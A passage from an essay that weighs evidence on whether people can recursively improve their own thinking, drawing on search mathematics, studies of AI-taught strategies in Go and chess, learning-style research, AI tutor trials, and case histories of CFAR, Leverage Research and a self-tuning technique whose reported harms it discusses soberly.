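Suppose someone is considering 20 yes-or-no habits, such as getting up early, drinking coffee, studying in silence and reviewing notes before bed. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. If every habit's effect depends on all the others, trying one combination may not help predict how well another will work. The only way to be sure of finding the best is then to try them all, which would take about 20,000 years at one a week.

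If the habits work independently, the person can change one at a time and keep each change that helps. With twenty habits, they can find the best combination in twenty tests, and a twenty-first habit adds only one more test.

Real habits fall somewhere in between. Bedtime and rising time depend heavily on each other, but neither has much to do with whether someone studies from paper or a screen. If the habits fall into five groups of four that interact only within the group, each group needs 16 tests, for a total of 80. If any of the 190 pairs of habits can interact but larger sets have no further effect, 211 well-chosen tests are enough to work out the value of all million combinations. The number of tests needed depends much more on how many habits act together than on how many there are.

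Interactions between habits can also trap people who change one thing at a time. Someone who sleeps from one until nine may feel worse if they only get up earlier, and no better if they only go to bed earlier, but much better if they do both. In the extreme case, where all 20 habits interact at random, about 50,000 combinations (one in 21) are better than every combination that differs from them by a single habit, so a person could get stuck at any of them.

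In practice, each test also takes a long time. Suppose a person's daily output varies by about 30 per cent around its average. To have a good chance of detecting a habit that raises output by 5 per cent, they would need to record about 1,130 days, half with the habit and half without. Testing twenty habits one after another would take 62 years. They could test all twenty in about three years by tossing a coin for each habit every morning to decide whether to follow it that day, because each day would provide evidence about every habit. This works only for habits whose effects start and end within a day.

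A habit that raised output by 20 per cent would take about 70 days to detect. Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of days needed, so the remaining improvements become much harder to find as people use up the large ones. This is a better reason to expect diminishing returns than the number of combinations.

### Starting again after a change

An old solution is often a good place to start after a small change. Suppose a new job changes the value of any weekly routine by at most two hours of useful work. If the person's old routine was the best one before, it is now at most four hours worse than the new best, because it can have lost two hours while another gained two. The person can keep the old routine while looking for a better one. In the example with five groups of habits, a change that affects only one group requires 16 new tests instead of 80.

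Large changes, such as having a baby, can make an old routine useless. Successful self-improvement also changes the learner. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues showed in 2003 that worked examples help beginners but can hold back people who already know the subject. A self-improver therefore has to keep changing methods. But this change is predictable, so it doesn't require a new search through every possibility.

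Long-term growth depends heavily on whether the search has to restart each time. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, argued that machines would not improve themselves explosively because each increase in intelligence would be harder to design than the last. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, and a mind of intelligence 1 can design one of intelligence 2. If every design starts from scratch, the sequence runs 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and never passes 4. If each mind can build on the previous design and only has to work out the improvement, the sequence runs 1, 2, 3.16, 4.41, 5.72 and keeps rising by steps that approach 1.5, which is steady growth rather than a foom. People are closer to the second case because they keep most of what they have learned.

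The searching needed for each improvement might grow exponentially, but that would not necessarily prevent a foom either, because in a foom the ability to search would also grow exponentially. If each improvement makes someone 20 per cent faster at searching and the next one takes 20 per cent more searching, every improvement takes the same time and the person's search speed grows exponentially. If the next one takes 50 per cent more searching, each improvement takes 25 per cent longer than the last. After ten improvements, the person searches 6.2 times as fast as at the start, but the next improvement takes 9.3 times as long as the first. The objection works only if the searching needed grows faster than the ability to search, which the commenter did not argue.

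### Deciding when to stop looking

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people don't look for the best option and usually couldn't find it if they did. He said they instead set a standard and take the first option that meets it, which he called satisficing. The total number of options then hardly matters. If one in a hundred combinations is good enough, someone who tries them at random will find one after about 100 attempts on average, whether there are a million combinations or a billion.

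This answers the objection well for anyone who wants a useful improvement, but a foom requires the person to keep raising the standard. If the quality of strategies follows a bell curve, the best of 100 random strategies will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of a million about 4.9, so ten thousand times as much searching less than doubles the gain. To do better, a self-improver would have to learn where good strategies are likely to be.

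People can also decide how much searching is worthwhile. In rational metareasoning, which Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed for computers around 1990, each piece of thinking is an action that takes time or effort and has an expected benefit. I. J. Good had already proposed that a rational person should allow for the time and effort of theorising. For example, a student might hear of a new study method that takes five hours to try and has a one-in-five chance of cutting study time by a fifth. The trial is worthwhile if 200 hours of study lie ahead, because the expected saving is eight hours, but not if only 50 hours remain, because the expected saving is then two hours.

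But the student has to estimate the one-in-five figure. That takes thought, deciding how carefully to estimate it takes more, and so on without end. In practice, people stop this regress with a rule they don't deliberate about, such as spending one afternoon on any method a friend recommends. They can change the rule later if it works badly. The rule may not be the best one, but a self-improver only needs one that is good enough.

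But experience is an unreliable guide to which rules work. In *Learning to make better decisions*, the psychologist Falk Lieder suggests that people learn how to think partly the way they learn habits, by repeating whatever brings a reward. Careful thinking is tiring and may lead to an unwelcome conclusion, and its benefits often come years later, while a flattering mistake feels good at once. The same investment strategy can also make money on one stock and lose it on another. People who adjust their thinking according to how it feels or how things turn out may therefore learn the wrong lesson.

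### Worst cases and ordinary cases

The objection about the effort of finding the best way to think resembles an argument some people make about machines. They argue that many useful problems become so much harder as they grow that a more intelligent machine could solve only slightly larger ones. Gwern replies that the theorems behind this argument usually concern exact answers to the worst possible cases, while people and machines mostly need good answers to ordinary ones.

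One of Gwern's examples is finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips. Yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. People can also change a problem to make it easier. A warehouse robot doesn't need to see as well as a person if there are barcodes on the floor, and a person who keeps forgetting appointments can write them down.

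Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and work that OpenAI published a day earlier refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which assumed that finding yes-or-no choices that satisfy a list of small conditions takes exponential time. Some problems still provably need exponential time, including finding the best move in chess on ever larger boards, but the proofs apply only when the answer must be exact in every case.

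If all 20 habits interacted, the new algorithms would not help, because they start with a complete list of conditions. The self-improver has no such list and learns about a combination only by trying it. The algorithms don't yet help with practical puzzles either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could hold. The way running time grows on extremely large inputs may therefore tell us very little about problems of the size people face.

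Gwern's argument therefore undermines the claim that hard search problems make a foom impossible. But only machines can use some of the workarounds Gwern describes, such as adding hardware or running many copies.

### Strategies that computers found

Computers can do some of the searching for self-improvers. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, had a computer work out the best way to plan in a simple game, then taught it to people. Players moved a spider from the centre of a web to its edge in three steps. Each location held a hidden gain or loss, and players could pay $1 to reveal any of them before moving. The gains and losses were at most $4 at the first step, $8 at the second and $48 at the third.

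The researchers treated planning as a series of decisions about where to look next and calculated the value of each look at every stage. The best strategy was to check the end points first. A player who found +48 should go straight there without checking anything on the way. This method avoids the regress in metareasoning because the computer does the demanding calculation before anyone plays.

One group of players received feedback on their planning. When they looked in the wrong place, the program made them wait and showed them where they should have looked. Another group received feedback only on the moves they chose, and a third received none. Everyone then took a test without feedback. The scores below come from four separate experiments, on a scale where 0 is what a player would get by choosing at random and 100 is the best possible score, or a close estimate of it:

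| Test | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94 | 74 | 77 |
| Longer game about planning flights | 75 | 57 | 58 |
| Longer game, a day after training | 81 | 49 | 58 |
| Finding cheap hotels for a road trip | 52 | 49 | 44 |

The strategy carried over well to a longer game of the same kind and lasted at least a day. The benefit was much smaller in the road-trip task, where travellers had to end in a city with an airport and hotel prices varied most in those cities. The advantage over players given no feedback was 0.18 standard deviations, and the advantage over players given feedback on their moves could have been due to chance. Callaway and colleagues expect even less transfer in real life, because doing both tasks in one session made it easier to see the connection.

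The players also kept using the strategy in a new setting where it wasn't especially effective. This supports part of the second objection, because they had learned a good strategy but not how to tell when conditions had changed enough to need a different one. *Leveraging AI to improve human planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) extends the method to problems where people can't observe everything they need to know, which are more like everyday decisions. But in this version, too, the computer discovers the strategy and people learn it.

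A strategy can be hard to find but easy to copy. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) asked people to make ten moves through a network, gaining or losing points with each. Players who always took the largest immediate reward could make at most 2,000 points. Those who first accepted three losses of 50 points reached rewards of 400 and could make up to 2,650. In the groups without machines, only one person in 600 discovered this strategy. A learning program discovered it in about five minutes, using 20,000 practice games.

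In 15 other groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were copies of such a program. People in each later generation chose a player from the previous generation to watch, usually the one with the highest score, and then solved new networks themselves. The programs played only in the first generation, but in nine of these groups, people in all four later generations used the strategy. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the people in the later generations also described it in their own words, so they were not just copying moves.

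The strategy died out in the other six groups. In pilot experiments, strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves were too complex for people to learn and pass on. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery lasts among people only if it is hard to find, easy to learn and visibly better than what they already do.

### Go and chess players

In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go, which professionals had spent their careers finding good strategies for. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke Jie, then the world's top player, who said after his own defeat in 2017 that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". His remark suggests a whole community of experts can get stuck at a local maximum.

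Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a strong Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals had made since 1950. The professionals' play changed little in quality until 2016, then improved sharply. Players also began to depart earlier in the game from known sequences of moves.

Memorising the machine's moves can't explain all of the players' improvement. The 60 per cent of moves that differed from the program's choice also got better. So did moves 21 to 50, although nearly every game had reached a position never played before by move 21. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a study of Korean players that also suggests the programs caused the improvement. Players with access to the programs improved significantly, while those doing military service,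 who had no access, did not.

The improvement did not keep accelerating. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of moves levelled off within two years (also summarised by Bilalić and colleagues). *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examined the opening moves of more than 118,000 games and found that the programs had caused only a modest and short-lived disruption. In the earlier growth equation, a better teacher raises k, the overall speed of learning, without changing p, the strength of the feedback. Such a teacher can produce a burst of progress that slows when people have learned what they can from it.

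The evidence from chess is less encouraging. Bilalić and colleagues analysed more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found mostly steady improvement over four decades. Recent neural-network engines had not yet had a significant effect on the best players. Strong chess programs had been available since the 1990s, so players may have had less left to learn.

Researchers have also tried to extract ideas from a chess program and teach them to people. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in the program's internal activity that distinguished its chosen plans from weaker ones. They kept those that helped an earlier version of the program improve and seemed to be missing from human games. In one resulting puzzle, White provokes a small weakness near Black's king, then gives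 up the queen for a bishop and a knight to gain a long-term advantage.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. They solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight of the thirteen ideas, did no better on three and did worse on two.

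It is remarkable that grandmasters could learn anything new from a few dozen examples. But the study had no control group, and it counted a move as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. They also did not test whether learning one idea helped the grandmasters learn the next.

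### Does each brain need its own method?

Strategies are worth copying only if what works for one person also works for others. According to the third objection, it doesn't, but the claim about determinism that opens the objection doesn't support this conclusion. Even if earlier events fix everything that happens in a mind, including whether its owner looks for better methods, people who look are still more likely to find some. Similarly, a chess program can improve through training even on an entirely deterministic computer.

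The claim about fit could be true whether or not minds are deterministic. It requires that the best method differ from person to person, not just that some people learn more than others. Suppose Anna learns ten facts from pictures and eight from text, while Ben learns six from pictures and four from text. Anna learns more than Ben, but pictures are the best method for both.

The best-known version of this idea is that people have learning styles, so that "visual learners" need pictures and "verbal learners" need words. To test it, researchers have to sort people by style, assign them to a method at random and give everyone the same test. In 2008 Harold Pashler and colleagues found hardly any studies that had done this, and several of those contradicted the idea. Virginia Clinton-Lisell and Christine Litzinger (2024) later pooled 21 studies and found that matching teaching to style improved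 learning by 0.31 standard deviations on average. But each group learned best from its own method on only about a quarter of the measures, and Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger judged the evidence too weak to justify teaching this way.

Learning styles are a crude way to sort brains, so their failure doesn't rule out a subtler kind of fit. People's scores change even without training, so the fact that some participants in training studies always improve much more than others may not be evidence of such a fit.

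Researchers can use a control group to estimate how much gains would vary without the training. If the standard deviation of gains is 10 points in the trained group and 9 in the control group, the standard deviation of the response to the training itself is about √(10² − 9²), or 4.4 points. Without the control group, a researcher would have estimated it at 10.

Jaeggi and colleagues reported in 2011 that n-back training improved reasoning only in the children who made the largest gains on the n-back task. Those children may have done better at both because they tried harder, so the result doesn't establish that the training suited them better. Joe Tidwell and colleagues showed in 2014 that dividing people by how much they improved on the training task can't establish whether training caused the difference between the groups.

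Some methods seem to suit nearly everyone. In 2013 John Dunlosky and colleagues reviewed ten study techniques and rated two highly, practice testing and spreading study over time, because they helped learners of different ages and abilities with many kinds of material. Someone who doesn't yet use these two techniques doesn't need to search for a method tailored to them.

Software that responds to each learner might do better still, and AI tutors have done well in some randomised trials. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with an AI tutor and another in an active-learning class, with the order varied between students. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. In a British trial by Google and the education company Eedi in 2025, 165 pupils got help with mathematics from human tutors or from an AI whose messages human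 tutors checked. Pupils helped by the AI solved 66 per cent of problems on the next topic, while those with human tutors alone solved 61 per cent.

The British result is about learning the next thing, but it covers only one step and the difference was modest. In a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than students without one, but scored 17 per cent lower in an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented this drop, but didn't raise exam scores above those of students who had practised without a chatbot.

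None of these trials shows that people need different methods. Kestin's tutor, for instance, gave immediate feedback and let students set their own pace, which might help anyone. To measure the effect of tailoring, researchers would have to compare a tutor that adapts to each student with an otherwise identical one that doesn't.

Robert Lindsey and colleagues did something close to this in 2014 with pupils learning Spanish. Their software reviewed some material on a fixed schedule and other material on a schedule that it adjusted to each pupil. In an exam after the end of term, pupils remembered 10 per cent more of the material on the personal schedules than of the material on the fixed one. The best schedule differed from pupil to pupil, as the third objection predicts for methods in general. But the software found each one by applying the same model of forgetting to everybody's answers,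 so no pupil had to find the right one by luck.

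## People and groups who tried to improve their own thinking

Most people who try to improve their own minds choose their methods and judge the results themselves. They have no software to track their progress and no comparison group to show how much they would have improved anyway. D_Malik's "miniature foom" had all of these problems. You can't tell from reports like his whether a method helped slightly or not at all, but an enormous benefit would be easier to detect. If someone became ten times as good at solving hard problems, their colleagues would notice without a controlled trial.

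### Tuning Your Cognitive Strategies

*Tuning Your Cognitive Strategies*, by the LessWrong user SquirrelInHell, is the most explicit attempt at a recursive mental technique. It compares the mind to a bubbling cauldron of thoughts and the conscious self to a cook with a very small spoon. The cook can taste only what rises to the top and has no hope of fixing the contents from there. But SquirrelInHell argued that people can improve their "cognitive strategies", the habits by which one thought leads to another.

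The brain normally improves these habits slowly. A habit produces a thought, the thought leads to an action, and the action turns out well or badly, perhaps weeks later. People shorten this process when they feel pleased with a good idea before acting on it. SquirrelInHell wanted to shorten it further by rewarding the habit itself as it operates.

A beginner picks a puzzle that takes a few minutes and lies outside their expertise, because familiar thinking goes by too quickly to observe. They bring the puzzle to mind and watch where their thoughts go, without trying to solve it. At first they may notice only the question and whatever came right after it. These thoughts are often flashes not yet in words, and SquirrelInHell claimed that five or more can pass in a second.

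The beginner then looks at the step from each thought to the next, which SquirrelInHell called a "delta". In one example, a person's mind goes blank, they notice this, tell themselves so, feel despair, and go blank again. The step into despair clearly doesn't help. In another, SquirrelInHell started planning something and then questioned the reasons for doing it, which seemed a useful step.

When a step is useful, the person lets themselves feel a brief "oh, nice!" without forcing their thoughts in any direction or punishing the bad ones. A good step can lead from one bad idea to another, so they can learn even from thinking that gets nowhere. Later they do the same in daily life, for instance when choosing their next task or after doing worse than expected, and look for steps that connect their thoughts to their goals.

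Finally, they apply the skill to itself by rewarding the steps that lead them to notice and reward steps, and by looking for better ways to do both. SquirrelInHell expected the skill to "quickly bootstrap itself into your most powerful and general thinking tool".

This is recursive in form, since getting better at strengthening mental habits would also help a person strengthen the habit of doing so. But it relies on snap judgements about which steps are useful. These don't have to be very accurate if their errors are random. If someone is right about a certain kind of step 60 per cent of the time, the majority of 100 such judgements will be right about 97 per cent of the time. Repetition doesn't correct a consistent error, however. Someone who always enjoys thinking of a clever reply to criticism will strengthen that habit even when the criticism is right.

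SquirrelInHell's partial remedy was to keep a rough record of how well each kind of step had worked. This takes real outcomes into account again, but they arrive no faster than before. The technique can therefore speed up the rewarding of habits much more than finding out which ones deserve it.

### Seven years of practice

Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong and writes there as Raemon, reposted the technique on the site and reviewed it after using it for seven years. He had taught it to three groups of about 20 people, and typically about a quarter of each group said it had shown them an obvious way to improve their thinking. In roughly three smaller groups, most people didn't seem to get it.

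So perhaps 15 people out of 60 noticed something useful on the day. Arnold didn't compare the exercise with another one, and any activity that makes people examine how they solve a puzzle might work as well. A participant's first impression doesn't show whether they were thinking better a month later.

Arnold's account of himself covers a much longer period. He learned some specific lessons from watching his thoughts, such as that when a problem felt too complicated, he often just needed to write more of it down. He also learned to run the easiest tests first, after he spent half an hour planning an elaborate series of tests and the first one failed for a silly reason. He also believes he improved more generally. Fourteen years before the review, five minutes of hard thought about a chess position could give him a headache. Shortly before writing it, he spent two weeks thinking about strategy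 almost constantly and didn't get a headache until a week and a half in.

Arnold asked a few people whether he had seemed smarter in recent years. They said maybe a bit, but not obviously, and added that they might not have noticed. Six years earlier, one colleague had told him, without being asked, that he seemed "kinda smarter". A large general improvement should have been easier to see, though colleagues who meet someone every week can miss a gradual change. If Arnold had recorded himself solving similar problems over the years, judges could have rated the recordings without knowing which came first.

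Arnold thinks most of his close colleagues also got better at this kind of thinking, though most of them don't do the exercise. Their progress suggests that years of demanding work may explain much of his own improvement. But he had practised only sporadically, so his case doesn't test what intensive training could do.

Other people's reports vary. One person reported considerable improvement in focus and creativity after 72 hours, while another practised for about four months and saw no visible direct benefit. If the gains compounded, one would expect the longer practice to bring the larger benefit. Arnold isn't sure that looking at the steps between thoughts adds anything to watching the thoughts themselves. He is more confident that it helps to judge an idea within a few seconds instead of waiting to see how it turns out.

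### Thinking only the necessary steps

Yudkowsky described a related method on Twitter while he and the writer Sarah Constantin were discussing someone's long introspective account of scheduling dates and later cancelling them. He said that if he noticed himself doing anything like that, he would work out which steps of thought were necessary, then retrain himself to perform only those steps "over the course of 30 seconds". Readers disagreed about whether the 30 seconds referred to the retraining or the improved thinking.

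He said that whenever a train of thought seems to have taken too long, he asks himself how he could have reached the same conclusion by a shorter route. He started doing this deliberately as a child. When something surprises him, he looks for a change in his thinking that would have predicted it better without making his other predictions worse.

In SquirrelInHell's method, a person rewards a step before knowing where it leads, whereas Yudkowsky waits until he has an answer and works backwards. He therefore has better evidence about which steps mattered, but hindsight can make the route look more obvious than it was. Looking back can also teach someone about a problem without helping them search faster. One critic said that after solving a mathematics problem they could see the key trick, but would still have to try a bunch of different things if they had to solve it again without knowing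 the answer.

Arnold tried to get around this by looking for clues he had missed. He writes out how he solved a problem, then the shortest route a much more intelligent person could have taken to solve it reliably, rather than by luck. The exercise takes him about half an hour.

Even if someone removed every wasted step, the gain would be limited. A person who wastes nine tenths of their thinking could become ten times faster, but they would then have no waste left to remove. To go further, they would have to find better steps, which cutting steps doesn't provide.

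Constantin replied that if Yudkowsky had done anything remotely like this, he must be radically smarter than people who practise slower kinds of introspection. She didn't know whether to be impressed or to disbelieve him. Yudkowsky offered no measurements and allowed that the method might work only for him. He said that if he expected advanced AI to arrive later, he would tell somebody to try it for 30 years and see what happened. One sceptic observed that Yudkowsky has also said he often can't get himself to work even when he believes the work is urgent.

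### The dispute over rationality training

In *Extreme Rationality*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2009) considered this kind of failure, akrasia, the most important limit on people's success. He compared willpower to the ingredient that runs out first in a chemical reaction. Adding more of the other ingredients produces nothing extra, and better decisions likewise don't help someone who doesn't carry them out.

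By "x-rationality", Alexander meant the techniques taught on LessWrong and similar sites that go beyond what an intelligent, scientifically literate person already knows. He had gained a great deal of mental clarity from them, but he wanted to know about practical benefits such as money, status and scientific discoveries. When another member had asked people how the techniques had improved their lives, only a handful replied, and few of the benefits they listed were practical. Alexander thought even these replies probably overstated the benefits, because people who have spent a long time learning something want to believe that it helped.

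Alexander found no encouragement in history either. Alfred Korzybski founded a movement for clearer thinking called general semantics and claimed it could have prevented the Second World War, but his followers did not include an unusual number of geniuses. Alexander also couldn't think of anyone who had started out merely above average, taken up x-rationality, and become smart and successful because of it, though a human foom would have produced such a person.

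Alexander guessed, without data, that the correlation between x-rationality and success was closer to 0.1 than to 1. At 0.1, people two standard deviations above average in x-rationality would be, on average, only 0.2 standard deviations above average in success. His guess concerned the techniques people had in 2009. He allowed that someone might develop much better ones, but he didn't think people would get there by trying harder to overcome their biases.

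His other explanation was that most people already think well enough about matters that affect them directly, often without knowing how. Good pool players don't calculate the paths of the balls, and learning calculus wouldn't help them much. This is a problem for any technique that relies on conscious analysis. SquirrelInHell's technique at least aims at automatic habits.

Alexander also proposed that readers count their conscious decisions for a while, noting how often x-rationality had a serious chance of changing the result and whether they then did what they had decided. When he tried this for a few days, he found that he made fewer conscious decisions than he had thought, almost never used x-rationality in them, and often failed to follow through when he did use it.

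The first reply to the post listed predictable mistakes that better training should prevent. People spend years preparing for a career without looking up the pay or their chances of getting a job. They try to persuade others by explaining what they want themselves. They decide they are bad at something and stop learning it, or drive too close to the car in front to get home half a second earlier.

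Avoiding these mistakes could help people a lot, and some of the corrections take little willpower, which partly answers Alexander's point about akrasia. But most of the corrections help only once. Someone who researches careers properly will choose a better one but won't find their next mistake any faster. The exception is no longer giving up on whole areas of learning, because that lets a person acquire other skills.

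### A year after the workshop

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs four-day workshops, tried to measure the effects of its training. In Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study*, 196 people who attended between February 2014 and April 2015 filled in a survey shortly before their workshop, and 135 of them (69 per cent) filled in another about a year later. Their average age was 27. CFAR had run a small randomised trial in 2012, but this study had no control group, because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and keep them away for a year.

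Participants reported improvements on 13 of the 24 measures in the main results, when chance alone would produce about one significant result. These are some of the changes, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Using effective approaches to projects | 0.45 |
| Finding emotions a help, not a hindrance | 0.41 |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 |
| Rate of picking up useful techniques | 0.34 |
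| Conscientiousness | 0.24 |
| Happiness | 0.19 |
| Believing that people can change (not significant) | 0.07 |
| Income (not significant) | 0.05 |
| Hours worked (not significant) | −0.10 |

The two largest improvements are among the easiest to doubt. Keys warned that the workshops taught people to value planning for obstacles, which is part of the first measure, and to get their emotions to help them. Participants might therefore have learned which answers sounded good without changing what they did. Income is harder to misjudge, and it didn't rise detectably, though a year is a short time for better habits to affect it.

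CFAR also tested reasoning directly. In one puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George; Jack is married and George is not. Participants had to work out whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Before the workshop, 34 per cent of participants got it right, and afterwards 43 per cent of a different group of participants did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. CFAR learned nothing from three tests of other biases, because participants hadn't shown a significant bias to begin with.

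For a human foom, the important measure is how often people picked up techniques that helped them. Before the workshop, they reported finding one every 98 days, or about 3.7 a year. A year later, they reported finding one every 59 days, or about 6.2 a year. They didn't hear about new techniques more often, but they tried more of them, and the share that worked rose from 31 to 39 per cent. Taken at face value, these figures show that the rate of self-improvement increased. But they depend on people's memories of what had helped, and a workshop that teaches people to look for techniques may also make them quicker to count something as a technique.

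The timing of the second survey gives a rough test of whether the gains compounded. People answered it between 190 and 564 days after the first, and those who answered later had, if anything, improved slightly less (a correlation of −0.05). Keys used this to argue that participants weren't simply getting better with age. It also counts against compounding, because gains that built on each other should have been larger after eighteen months than after six. But with so few people, the study could have missed a modest upward trend.

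The 31 per cent who never replied may have benefited less. The first tenth of people to reply had improved about three times as much as the rest on a combined measure. When Keys extended the trend among the later respondents to the non-responders, the overall improvement fell only slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51. The lack of a control group is harder to correct for. For example, satisfaction with romantic life rose mainly because more participants were in relationships, and many people in their twenties find a partner anyway.

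### Eight years at Leverage Research

Leverage Research asked its members for much more than four days at a workshop. The philosopher Geoff Anders founded it in 2011, planning to understand individual minds first, then groups and societies, and to use that knowledge to improve the world. According to Leverage Research (2023), the project eventually grew to 45 collaborators. Many of them lived and worked in the same building in Oakland, California.

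The journalist Lydia Laurenson writes in *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* that nearly everyone at Leverage worked on improving themselves while refining the tools they used to do it. That made it one of the most serious attempts at the kind of loop D_Malik had proposed. In 2017 Anders promised the investor Peter Thiel that the group would find or create ten "masters" of their disciplines within three years. Laurenson had her article fact-checked, but she is a close friend of one of her main sources and says her own spiritual practice influenced how she told the story.

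The central tool was charting, in which people drew diagrams linking their actions to their beliefs and goals. In the procedure described in Leverage Research's *Summary of Leverage Introspection Research* (2024), a researcher asked someone to name an action they had taken, then repeatedly asked "What is good about that?" until they reached a basic goal. To check a belief, the person stated it while intending to tell the truth, and both of them watched for hesitation or other signs of resistance. The researcher then used the chart to predict what information would change the belief, supplied it, and looked for a change in what the person said and did.

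Some members reported striking benefits. Nevin Freeman, one of the first employees, charted his discomfort at walking past strangers and traced it to beliefs about how society decides who is creepy. When he felt those beliefs change, waves of relaxation went through his body, and he was less anxious in public afterwards. A researcher who had had cluster headaches since age seven felt cured after a charting session in 2016, and told Laurenson eight years later that the headaches were still much better. Others used charting to raise their scores in a computer game that depends on fast reflexes.

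The checks were weaker than they sound because the person who drew the chart often also chose the intervention and judged whether it had worked, and the subject knew what result was expected. Anxiety and headaches can also improve without treatment, and people get better at computer games by playing them.

Anders argued for doing without controls. He asked a colleague, Tyler Alterman, to imagine taking a pill and floating off the ground for five minutes, then taking another with the same result. Alterman wouldn't need a randomised trial to know that the pills worked. The argument holds for levitation because people never float without help, and it would hold for a human foom because nobody becomes many times more capable overnight for no reason. It doesn't apply to most of the changes that people at Leverage reported, because changes of those kinds also happen by themselves.

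From about 2015, some members began using energy healing and then bodywork, a kind of therapeutic touch. By 2016 the organisation was warning all recruits that its psychological techniques appeared to have side effects, including severe depression and paranoia. In July 2018 Emily Crotteau, known for her skill at bodywork, called a meeting about safety. Her colleagues reported panic attacks, rashes, tinnitus and temporary paralysis. She recommended slowing down. By her account, Anders rebuked her for making people less willing to experiment. Anders told Laurenson he thought Crotteau and her friends were trying to monopolise bodywork.

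Some members came to believe that harmful mental objects, which a few called demons, could pass between people. When colleagues claimed to sense information at a distance, Freeman asked them to show that they could tell whether someone was behind a wall. None of their evidence satisfied him. Zoe Curzi, a former researcher, wrote in 2021 that she had spent many months in near-constant terror of mental invasion and had symptoms of post-traumatic stress. In *Post-Leverage Effects in More Detail*, a former member describes panic and broken sleep after leaving in 2019. James Dama, who had joined partly for the psychological tools, still has panic attacks so severe that he can't drive.

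Other former members dispute some details of Curzi's account, and one person called the intellectual environment the best of their life. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, which draws on interviews with ten people associated with several such groups, describes Leverage as having been drawn into the occult. These accounts come from people who chose to speak, so they can't establish what share of members suffered harm. But several people independently describe serious and lasting distress, and even those who valued the research often mention alarming side effects.

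Anders dissolved the original project in mid-2019, two years into the three he had given himself to produce ten masters. Leverage Research says coordination between its teams had broken down. The organisation held an inquiry and, in findings published in 2022, attributed many of the bad experiences to an intense and unusual project with difficult social elements, and to the challenges of psychological self-improvement itself. Crotteau and Dama, who had taken part in the inquiry, told Laurenson that it had "whitewashed" what happened. The organisation still distributes some of its tools and has said it considers belief reporting and basic charting generally safe.

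Leverage Research maintains that the programme produced a working model of the mind and reproducible results. Some former members have founded companies or become coaches, but Leverage recruited people for their ambition and intelligence, so they might have done as well without the programme. No account describes anyone there gaining abilities on anything like the scale of a foom. Leverage's record is better evidence of what isolated, highly committed effort can achieve than the small number of top LessWrong contributors whom D_Malik's critic asked about. But Leverage is only one group, and its members spent much of their time dealing with conflicts and emergencies.

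### Risks of changing one's own mind

SquirrelInHell died by suicide. Some members of the community think self-modification practices probably contributed, while others say that people who come to harm after such experiments often do so despite the techniques rather than because of them. Arnold doesn't believe that Tuning Your Cognitive Strategies was a cause, but he worries that it can lead people to stranger practices that hurt them or change them in ways they don't notice.

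The technique carries risks. Some people cope with painful feelings by not looking at them closely, and learning to watch every thought can take that protection away. Others may notice an unproductive thought, feel ashamed of it, and then feel ashamed of the shame. SquirrelInHell warned people not to police their thinking, and advised those who need to feel in control to work on their emotions first. Nobody has recorded how everyone who tried the technique fared, so the size of these risks is unknown.

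Even a small risk adds up in a recursive process, because a self-improver faces it again with every new method. If each method carried a 3 per cent chance of serious harm, a person would have about a 54 per cent chance of trying twenty methods without serious harm.

Arnold advises people to stop if anything feels off. That is sensible, but it relies on the judgement of a person who is trying to change how they think. Anders told Laurenson that his reasoning "did not work nearly as well" during Leverage's most troubled period, perhaps because of the experiments. Friends and relatives outside the group might have noticed problems sooner, but some staff had lost touch with theirs.

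## Tools, culture and programs that improve themselves

Leverage Research tried to improve minds directly. Half a century earlier, Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, had planned a similar loop that would improve tools rather than brains. He wanted a small team to build tools for thinking, use them to build better tools, and keep going. His team never got far ahead of the rest of the world. But loops like his have compounded for decades in computing and for millennia in human culture, helped by resources that a person training alone doesn't have.

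### A team that improves its own tools

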